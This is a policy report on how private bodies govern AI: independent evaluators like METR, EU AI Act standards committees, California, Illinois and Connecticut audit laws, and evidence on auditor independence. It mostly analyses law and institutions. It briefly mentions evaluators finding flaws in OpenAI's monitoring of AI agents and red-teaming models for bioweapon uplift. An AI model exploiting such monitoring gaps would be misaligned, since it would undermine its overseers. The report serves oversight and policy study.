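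A public evaluator may not be able to work alone. Adan and colleagues examined three joint exercises by an international network of state institutes, and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran a model. Adan and colleagues say that independent evaluation requires freedom to judge and publish, the technical means to repeat a test, and an institution that lasts. Kenya's institute had state authority but depended on others for the technical means.

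Agreements with AI companies let governments test models without passing a law. The US center's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. More recently, six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. As with METR's arrangements, companies that sign voluntarily can usually withdraw.

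Governments also listen to private evaluators. In September 2026 METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on the Hugging Face incident. This is recognition, one of the steps by which credit rating agencies were co-opted. Reliance, another step, would begin when an evaluator's finding had a legal effect, such as permission to release a model. A few newer rules, including the EU's code of practice and a law in Illinois, do call for outside evaluation or audits.

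Such duties are rare elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer of the most advanced models but matter as markets or rule-makers. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions requires the developer of a general-purpose model to have it evaluated.

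The survey also covers public evaluation bodies, almost all of which lack the power to act on what they find. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the states running these bodies are building the capacity to observe models rather than imposing duties on the companies that make them. This is because the companies are abroad, and a government in, say, Chile cannot license or tax them. For such a government, a published METR report may be the best evidence available about a model its citizens use, even though METR has no obligation to it and Anthropic decided what METR could publish.

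### Regulators, expert witnesses or reporters?

The case for calling evaluators regulators in substance starts with the work they do. METR's staff sit in a developer's offices, read its internal documents, interview employees, try to defeat its safeguards and report on whether it keeps its promises. Governments send inspectors to do much the same in banks, nuclear plants and food factories. Anthropic has compared METR's position to that of the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside large banks. English judges likewise considered what the Takeover Panel did, as well as the source of its power.

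METR lacks the legal powers of bank examiners. American law gives examiners the right to enter a bank, and the agency that sends them can punish it. Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. The Takeover Panel had no statutory power either, but the Stock Exchange could expel a firm that broke the Panel's code. The Bangladesh Accord could cut a factory off from more than 200 brands. No customer, investor or agency has promised to do anything comparable to a developer that METR criticises.

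Evaluators more closely resemble expert witnesses, who give an informed opinion and leave the decision to somebody else. But a court can order a company to hand over documents, and the other side can question the expert about every page. METR's readers can neither compel Anthropic to release the evidence it removed nor question METR about it. A newspaper can print what it likes without showing the company its article, but its reporters seldom get inside the company. Evaluators accept some control over what they publish in exchange for seeing far more than a reporter would.

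Independent AI evaluators do some of the work of a government regulator but lack its authority. They inspect, publish their findings and help set standards, but others decide what to permit and what to punish. In most places, the developers themselves make those decisions. Evaluators are useful because governments, boards and investors can act only on what they know, but it is a mistake to count their presence as regulation.

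Charnock and colleagues suggest changes that would narrow the gap. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could redact only narrowly defined information and would have to say which recommendations it accepted. Serious problems that it left unresolved would go to its board, and to a government body if nothing else worked. Referral to government matters most, because if a government undertook to investigate whatever an evaluator referred to it, the evaluator would be in a position more like the Takeover Panel's.

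In the meantime, the best evidence about evaluators' influence would be a record of what developers did after each critical finding. For example, METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of AI agents. OpenAI says it has repaired those affecting its live systems, but METR has not verified this. Such repairs require little of a developer and make it safer. A finding that called for delaying a valuable model by months would be a much harder test of the arrangement, because the developer would have a strong reason to ignore the evaluator or stop inviting it.

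## Do AI standards bodies perform a governmental role?

Evaluators such as METR often test AI systems against limits that developers set for themselves. In the European Union, private standards bodies write some of the limits instead, and companies that follow them gain a legal advantage. Two of these bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its counterpart for electrical goods, CENELEC, are drafting the technical standards for the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024.

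### From a private draft to a legal presumption

The AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but states many of them in general terms. Article 17, for example, requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how it designs, tests and monitors its product. "Harmonised standards" supply the details. EU product law has worked this way since 1985, with legislators setting essential requirements and private bodies adding the technical content.

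The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The Commission starts by making a formal request. It sent CEN and CENELEC the first one for AI in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and a replacement in 2025. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, then drafts the standards. Commission officials can attend its meetings and explain the law, but they have no vote and do not write the text. The public can comment on a finished draft, and the national standards bodies that make up CEN and CENELEC then vote on it.

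Next, the Commission assesses whether the standard meets the Act's requirements and the Commission's own request. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. This citation gives the standard legal force, because authorities must then presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the Act it covers. The European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission may restrict or withdraw the citation.

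EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first AI standard to complete the process. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication. The Commission's citation appeared on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's law firm briefing, *Horizon Scanner* (2026), confirms that providers who follow the standard are presumed to comply with Article 17.

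Companies don't have to use the standard. Suppose two companies sell recruitment software. One adopts EN 18286, so an inspector who doubts its procedures needs a reason to set aside the presumption that they comply with Article 17. The other writes its own procedures and has to persuade the inspector that they comply. The second route is riskier and probably more expensive, so most companies are likely to take the first. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* notes that the presumption extends only to requirements that a cited standard covers, so EN 18286 creates no presumption about the software's accuracy or its training data.

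When the Commission cites a standard, a private judgement brings a legal benefit, as it did under the American rule of 1975 that gave credit ratings legal weight. But the Commission has kept more control, because it reads each standard before citing it, while American regulators accepted in advance whatever grades the agencies would issue.

### Late standards and a postponed law

CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 for delivering the AI standards. The replacement request gave them until August 2026, according to slides from the Council of the EU, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives August 2025. They missed both dates for most of the standards. In October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only one with a citation.

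In a newsletter, Smith blames the complexity of the work, the limited resources of the standards bodies and the need for agreement in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. The committee also had no international work to adapt for some of the Act's requirements.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an October 2025 plan for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be ready by the last quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus. That is a serious worry, because agreement among many interests is one of the main reasons for trusting a private committee to write standards.

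EU legislators then postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. They did this through an amending regulation of 8 July, whose text is in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, education and border control, and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products already under EU safety law.

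The official reasons for the delay included the missing standards and problems in setting up national authorities. People who apply for jobs through automated screening must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection, partly because JTC 21, a private committee, had not finished its work. JTC 21 has no legal power to suspend a law, but legislators had made the Act hard to apply without the committee's standards. This dependence is better evidence of governmental influence than the committee's formal powers are.

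### Who sits on the committee

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that big technology companies prevailed in JTC 21. According to the Ombudsman's summary of the complaint, the group also objected that the public could not see the committee's minutes or find out whose interests its members represented.

The European Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts, according to a 2025 questionnaire. This is weak evidence. The Commission has no official statistics, and JTC 21's document platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. "Independents" might include consultants who work for technology companies, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to disclose their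 clients. A head count is also a poor measure of influence, since experts who are paid to take part can attend more meetings and draft more of the text.

Organisations representing small firms, workers and consumers also take part in the work. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management, the European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU helps to fund ANEC and the trade union confederation, with average yearly grants of €1.37 million and €366,000 respectively, but the money has to cover their work on all standards.

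The Commission defended industry's central role by saying that companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. It refused to apply its expert groups' ban on conflicts of interest to the committee because the ban would exclude AI providers. This is a good reason to allow company experts, but it does little to justify keeping their employers secret. About disclosing employers, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

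The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness. The Commission had apparently followed the existing rules, which let the public see little of how the committee works.

### What two court rulings decided

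*James Elliott* (2016) was a dispute between an Irish builder and a supplier of crushed stone, which was covered by a harmonised standard. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that it could interpret the standard even though a private body had written it, because a harmonised standard is part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. The judges relied on the Commission's control over the process, and said the Commission must monitor the drafting in detail and check the final text.

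In practice, the ruling mainly affected the Commission, which revised its template for requests, wrote guidance on checking standards and moved its citations to the legislative series of the Official Journal. The ruling did not make CEN a public body or decide whether people harmed by a bad standard could sue its authors.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, which standards bodies normally sell, and the Commission had refused. Euronews (2024) reports that the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure and overturned a 2021 judgment that had upheld the refusal. People should be able to read the law for free, even if a private body wrote it and holds the copyright.

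This ruling, too, imposed a duty on the Commission and not on the standards bodies. The European Ombudsman pointed out in a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect before citation and is therefore not yet law, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The argument is consistent with the ruling, but it means that the public has no right to read a standard until the text is final. Before then, the public has only the consultation on the draft.

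The court therefore treats a standard as law once the Commission cites it, but still treats the body that wrote it as private. English judges, by contrast, reviewed the Takeover Panel's decisions directly because of the function the Panel performed. A company that objected to EN 18286 would presumably have to challenge the Commission's decision to cite it.

### Common specifications

Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss a deadline or deliver inadequate work. A company that follows them gets the same kind of presumption. This power might be a threat to keep the standards bodies working, a fallback in case they fail, or an imitation of their work.

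A common specification would look like imitation, since it would be a public version of what JTC 21 produces. So far the Commission's power to adopt one has been only a distant fallback. In February 2026, long after the first missed deadline, the Commission said it was not planning common specifications for AI but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It said it might publish guidance in the meantime. Legislators then postponed the high-risk rules instead of waiting for the Commission to write the missing texts.

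The power has not worked well as a threat. The standards were still late, and JTC 21's members now have some reason to doubt that the Commission will use the power. The Commission may have held back because it would need many of the same experts to write the rules itself. It says it has enough expertise to review the standards, and about a dozen officials commented on all the drafts in February 2025, but reviewing a draft is easier than writing one.

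The threat may be stronger in other areas of product law. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* describes common specifications as increasingly important. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warns in *Common Specifications* that adding such specifications to more laws before a wider reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty.

The Commission proposed that reform in October 2026. It would clarify when common specifications can serve as a back-up and cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) adds that the Commission could send some requests to bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the recognised body for telecommunications. Adach (2026), in *Revision of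 Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the problems that prompted the reform. The Parliament and the Council have not yet approved the reform.

The proposal reverses the usual roles, because the private bodies are the incumbents, having written European standards for 40 years, and the Commission is looking for ways around them. A rival body's standard might count as a bypass of CEN if companies could choose between it and a CEN standard on the same subject. A common specification that exists only where there is no harmonised standard would fill a gap, because companies would have no other official standard to choose.

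### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the Commission relied on a Code of Practice instead, and by October 2026 it had not requested any standards for them. Its own AI Office organised the drafting and appointed independent experts to lead it. About a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaigners, could comment on successive drafts. The Commission published the Code in July 2025, less than a year after the first meeting.

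Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, and Meta refused in 2025. The Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but European Parliament Research points out that only harmonised standards carry the presumption of conformity. The Code's drafters had an easier job than JTC 21 because they were writing for few developers and their text did not have to be precise enough to support a legal presumption.

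The Code is a better example of imitation than common specifications. The Commission borrowed the standards bodies' method of drafting with outside participants, but it chose who led the work and set the timetable itself. It also divided the cases, leaving high-risk systems to JTC 21 and keeping the most advanced models for itself.

### Standards that depend on customers and courts

Other AI standards have no special status under the Act. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, sets out how organisations should manage their AI systems. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework has a similar purpose, but it comes from a US government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rather than a private body.

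AI standards gain force when others rely on them. A bank can put ISO/IEC 42001 in a contract and sue a supplier that stops following it. A government department can accept bids only from certified companies, which makes the standard practically compulsory for firms that depend on public contracts. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) suggests that courts may use standards to decide who is responsible for harm from AI. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered a defence to companies that followed ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and corrected their own violations.

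In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who said that companies were beginning to use ISO/IEC 42001 but that few other international AI standards had caught on. One obstacle to adoption is that AI developers have no dominant customer. Apple can make its suppliers follow a labour standard, but so many industries use AI models that no single buyer has comparable power over developers.

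The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy Article 17 because the standard and the Act had different objectives and defined risk differently. Under ISO's general approach, risk is uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its objectives, whereas the Act defines it by the likelihood and severity of harm. A company could manage risk well in ISO's sense and still treat job applicants badly. The decision shows that the Commission does not automatically approve what standards bodies offer it.

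| Document | Who writes it | Legal effect under the AI Act | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | JTC 21, at the Commission's request | Presumption of compliance with Article 17 | Cited in October |
| Common specification | The Commission | Presumption for the requirements it covers | None planned as of February |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts, in a process the Commission organised | A way to show compliance, without a presumption | In use |
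| ISO/IEC 42001 | An international committee | No presumption | Some companies use it |
| NIST framework | A US government agency | No presumption | Voluntary |

### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo argue that private standards are the best available way to govern AI. They warn against the "nirvana fallacy", the economist Harold Demsetz's term for rejecting a workable arrangement because it falls short of an impossible ideal. In their view, private bodies have more expertise than governments, adapt faster and work more easily across borders. Governments also have a poor record of choosing technical standards. In the 1990s, for example, the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let police read encrypted messages, and abandoned it after a researcher found serious flaws.

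Competition is central to their argument. Wi-Fi became the usual way to connect devices to local networks because it was faster than Bluetooth and had a longer range, though many people had expected Bluetooth to win. Standards bodies also compete. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, and several browser developers founded the World Wide Web Consortium because they were tired of slow debates at another standards body.

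These examples are less relevant to AI safety than they seem. Someone who buys a device with a poor wireless standard gets a slow connection and can buy a different device next time. If recruitment software discriminates, it harms rejected applicants, who chose neither the software nor the standard. Like the tannery that could pick its own pollution limit, the company has a reason to prefer the cheapest standard. Roberts and Ziosi draw a similar distinction, writing that companies need little encouragement to adopt standards that make products work together, but usually need pressure from regulators, customers or public opinion to adopt standards that protect others.

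Mueller and Yoo acknowledge the danger of industry capture but argue that careful design and government support can reduce it. Their comparison with "traditional" regulation is harder to make than they suggest, because their main example of such regulation, the AI Act, itself relies on private standards. JTC 21's delays are evidence against the claim that private bodies are faster, although the committee may have been slow because it had to satisfy a complicated law.

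### Committees and questions of value

The strongest reason to worry about industry's influence is that AI standards can involve decisions about people's rights. The European Ombudsman mentioned the standards' potential impact on fundamental rights when she pressed the Commission about openness.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and a company's past records suggest that 60 of the men and 40 of the women are suitable. Software that follows the records will select 60 men and 40 women. Selecting the same total at equal rates means taking 50 of each, so ten men rated suitable are rejected and ten women rated unsuitable are accepted. If the records reflect past discrimination, equal rates may be fairer and even more accurate. An engineer can calculate both results but has no special authority to choose between them. Roberts and Ziosi note that there is no universal formula for fairness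 and that discrimination law varies widely between countries.

A committee could leave the choice to each company, but the company would then be deciding how to judge itself. The Commission's checklist also discourages this, because it calls for clear standards that leave no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that others can reproduce. These criteria are sensible for measuring the strength of a bolt, but when applied to fairness they push JTC 21 to settle a disputed question.

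Mueller and Yoo reply that a well-run process can give different groups a place to negotiate such questions. That may be true of JTC 21, where unions and consumer groups join the discussions. But only national standards bodies have a formal vote, so they can overrule these groups. One safeguard is that the presumption applies only to the AI Act, so a rejected applicant can still sue under discrimination law, though many applicants will not know that they have a case.

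### Dividing the work

Roberts and Ziosi propose that standards bodies handle "trailing-edge" issues, which experts already understand fairly well, and partner with faster institutions on "leading-edge" technical issues. For example, an international standard might require companies to test a model for bias and record the results, while a partner maintained and updated the tests as models changed. Possible partners include MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes benchmarks, and the state AI institutes.

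The division fits what each kind of institution does well. JTC 21 would have had less to agree on if it could have left the detailed tests to someone else. But the tests often determine how demanding a requirement is, and some of the faster institutions are closer to industry than the standards bodies. The Frontier Model Forum, which Roberts and Ziosi mention as a source of technical guidance, is an alliance of leading AI developers. If it wrote the tests, its members could have more influence over the rules than they have in JTC 21. State institutes would be safer partners in this respect.

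### Delegates with some leverage

Of the five kinds of private body, CEN and CENELEC are closest to delegates of the state. The Commission gives them a task, monitors the work, checks the result and decides whether it will have legal effect. They differ from an ordinary delegate, such as a company that guards prisoners, because AI providers are free to ignore their standards. They also keep control of the technical content, which the Commission can reject but not rewrite.

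The European Commission had no service for writing the standards that support the EU AI Act, so it asked the European standards bodies to write them. These bodies are therefore not bypassing the Commission, and a company that follows EN 18286 must still answer to the authorities that enforce the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 complements AI laws where they apply, because a certified company must obey them too, and fills a gap where there are none.

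The Commission has less control than the word "delegate" implies. It can refuse to cite a standard, but it cannot make JTC 21 finish one, and its power to write a replacement is of little use if it lacks the experts or the will. In 2026 the EU delayed its rules for high-risk systems by a year or more, partly because JTC 21's standards were not ready.

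## What changes when the law licenses or requires private AI auditors?

The EU's AI Act lets private committees write technical standards, but public authorities still check whether companies obey the law. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, in which private organisations would supervise AI developers and governments would supervise those organisations. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would regulate. They first published the idea in 2019. American legislators have since taken up parts of it, but they disagree about whether developers should have to take part and what they should gain by passing an audit.

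### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark see two faults in existing AI rules. Legislators cannot turn aims such as fairness into technical requirements quickly enough. They therefore leave the job to standards bodies, whose members end up making political choices without answering to voters. A regulatory market would divide the work differently:

1. The government decides what results it wants. These can be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as a ban on hiring software that puts protected groups at an unjustified disadvantage.
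2. Private organisations apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve those results.
3. The law requires every developer to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. Developers choose which one and can switch.
4. The private regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors the developer and penalises violations.
5. The government checks the results, and can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

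The private regulators would compete on price and efficiency. In theory they could not compete by being lenient, because each would have to deliver the required results to keep its licence. Hadfield and Clark expect the chance of profit to draw investors and engineers into building better oversight methods, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems.

A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. In one example, a facial recognition company picks a regulator licensed by three countries and so enters all three markets under one type of test. Each country still sets its own target for how evenly the software must treat different groups.

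Their most detailed example concerns biological weapons. A government would announce a date by which developers of the most advanced models must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find out what harm it could do. A group of experts would license companies whose testing "warrants high confidence" that terrorists could not use the model to get better at making toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and make the test more specific as they learned more.

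This example shows why regulating by results is difficult. A government can count road accidents and compare one regulator's clients with another's, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose the clients of a good regulator have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a bad one have a 5% chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% under the good regulator and 60% under the bad one, so the government could learn little from ten clean years about which kind it had licensed. The experts would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes technical knowledge that governments lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need to hire more experts of their own.

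### Co-option designed in advance

American regulators co-opted the credit rating agencies by giving their ratings legal effect first and setting conditions later. In a regulatory market, the government would set its conditions before a private regulator's approval had any legal effect. Existing evaluators such as METR and Apollo would be co-opted by design, gaining customers and legal authority that the state could take away. Hadfield and Clark expect non-profit evaluators to raise large donations or become businesses to compete for the work. A company founded to win a licence would be a delegate from the start, but an existing evaluator would lose some of its independence, because once its income depended on a licence it would have a reason not to embarrass the agency that issued it.

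A compulsory regulatory market would not be an institutional bypass, because developers would have to choose one of the private regulators and could not choose a public one instead. It would become a bypass if the government also ran its own inspectorate and let developers choose that instead.

Unlicensed evaluators might still offer the public an alternative to licensed ones. A reader who distrusted the official audit could look for METR's opinion, as readers of Anthropic's August risk report could. But METR needs access to form an opinion, and a developer that has already paid for a compulsory audit has less reason to give another evaluator access.

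### How California's bill lost its legal protection

California's Senate Bill 813 began as an optional scheme for certifying AI models and applications. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies as certifiers. Certification would protect against lawsuits for personal injury and property damage, unless the harm was intentional. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this kind of governance, sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifiers.

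The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), shows how far the protection went. Suppose a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. Nobody would owe the family anything, though the certifier might lose its designation.

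This version came closer to a bypass than a regulatory market does, though the institution it bypassed was the courts. Courts normally decide after an accident whether a company took reasonable care, but under the bill a certifier would have decided this beforehand. Developers could choose certification, but the people they injured could not refuse it.

The committee warned that certifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards. It also doubted that the attorney general could monitor them. The bill required the attorney general to designate at least one certifier but did not allow changes to a certifier's plan. Certifiers would also audit their own independence from the industry. A group of academics and AI experts replied that government agencies could not keep up with such fast-changing technology, and that independent experts could set strong standards while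 remaining accountable to the state.

Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, pointed out that companies could already tell a court that they had followed good standards. The court could count a certifier's standards in the company's favor if they were good and ignore them if they were poor, and the group saw no reason to take that decision away from the court. The objection was persuasive because the bill mattered mainly in cases where a court would have found the certified company careless.

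In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the protection. Courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, but an injured person could overcome that presumption with evidence. In May a Senate committee held the bill back. It returned in January 2026, and by June it had become a plan for a seven-member state commission that would write safety standards for auditors to apply. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

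The final version of California's SB 813 has neither the commission nor the legal protection. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate agreed by 39 to 0. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply to become "independent verification organisations", what qualifications they need, and when they can lose the title. No developer has to hire one, but if somebody sues over harm from AI, an audit that followed the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

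The final law therefore recognises private auditors without relying on them. A good audit may help a developer in court, but that is close to what Consumer Attorneys of California said courts could already do. Most of the bill's original incentive to seek certification is gone, so developers may see little reason to volunteer unless customers or insurers demand it. Assembly Bill 1405, a companion law that Newsom signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

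### Connecticut, Virginia and Congress

Fathom has also turned the idea into model legislation that other states can adapt. It drew on the work of Dean Ball, a policy researcher who compares private governance of AI to bank supervision. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, describes what states other than California have done. Connecticut went furthest, with an AI law passed in spring 2026. The law lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verification organisations for a multi-year pilot. Their certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

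U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft in June 2026 that would make such audits compulsory. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors, and large developers would have to retain one to check them twice a year. The center could discipline auditors and refer a developer's violations to the attorney general. AI Frontiers reports that the draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House in July.

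The federal draft leaves punishment to the government, while Hadfield and Clark would let private regulators collect fines. The draft is therefore less vulnerable to the constitutional objection that a federal appeals court upheld against horseracing's private regulator.

### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires audits but does not license auditors. The bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026).

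The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some AI developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties, including following its own framework.

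The auditor must be competent and have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises or take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions as far as security allows. The developer can apparently withhold the same passages from the attorney general and the state's emergency agency, although the Act elsewhere mentions unredacted reports held by these offices. If officials see only the redacted version, they will be little better placed than readers of METR's November report on Anthropic.

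Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. The fine alone is unlikely to change a large developer's plans, though a published finding that the developer broke its own safety rules might worry investors and customers.

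The larger weakness is that the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework. Illinois requires each developer to define thresholds for dangerous abilities but does not say where to set them. A developer with a cautious framework could fail an audit for missing one of its own deadlines, while a competitor with a lax framework passed. Hadfield and Clark's scheme would avoid this by having the government set the required results. Illinois also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but when California business groups opposed AB 1405, they argued that AI auditing still lacked comprehensive standards.

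Illinois now requires audits, which California had repeatedly declined to do. An early version of California's 2025 law on advanced AI included a yearly audit, but the final version did not. The Illinois Act also discourages companies from relying on a weaker federal law, because the state can accept compliance with federal rules instead of its own only if those rules require substantially equivalent or stricter audits.

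| Scheme | Must developers take part? | Does government approve the auditors? | What follows from the result? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Yes | Yes, by licence | The private regulator can penalise the developer | Proposal |
| SB 813 as introduced | No | Yes | A certificate blocks most injury lawsuits | Abandoned |
| SB 813 as signed | No | Yes, from 2028 at the latest | A court may consider the audit | Law |
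| Connecticut pilot | No | Yes, up to five | A certificate helps in court | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if large | No | Publication, and possible fines for violations | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| Federal discussion draft | Yes, if large | Yes, by licence | Referral to the attorney general | Succeeded by the FRONTIER Act |

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

AI Frontiers objects that under these schemes developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Illinois and California both forbid developers from making an auditor's fee depend on its findings, and Illinois also forbids either party from having a financial interest in the other. Under these rules, a developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. An auditor that charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep a client for five years therefore has $8 million of future fees at stake when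 it writes its first report.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since the 1990s, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

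Under the new system, the plants no longer picked their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings soon afterwards, and in the second year auditors earned more if they were more accurate.

Audits under the old system were unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the researchers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of the spread between plants), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

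Because the plants were assigned at random, the new system almost certainly caused these changes. But the system combined several reforms, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or the repeated readings.

### From chimneys to AI models

Gujarat's auditors already needed the regulator's approval to work, and most plants still got false reports. Licensing is therefore not enough to keep auditors honest when their clients choose and pay them and nobody checks their findings. This is a warning for California and Connecticut, which plan to approve auditors, and for Illinois, which lacks even that safeguard.

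Hadfield and Clark can reply that their scheme includes checks on results, as the successful version in Gujarat did. They also suggest that private regulators would expose competitors who cheated. But the Gujarat experiment stopped plants from choosing their auditors, while a regulatory market relies on developers' choice of regulator to create competition. A government could keep some competition by letting auditors compete for licences and then assigning licensed auditors to developers. Auditors would then have less reason to please developers, but also to charge less or work faster.

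There are far fewer AI developers than factories in Gujarat. Hadfield and Clark warn that a market with only two or three developers may not support several regulators. Suppose there are six large developers and three auditors, with two clients each. If developers paid their auditors directly, an auditor would be under heavy pressure to keep both clients, because losing one would halve its business. Central payment would therefore help more here than in a large market. Random assignment would help less, because an auditor could expect to work for any of the developers again.

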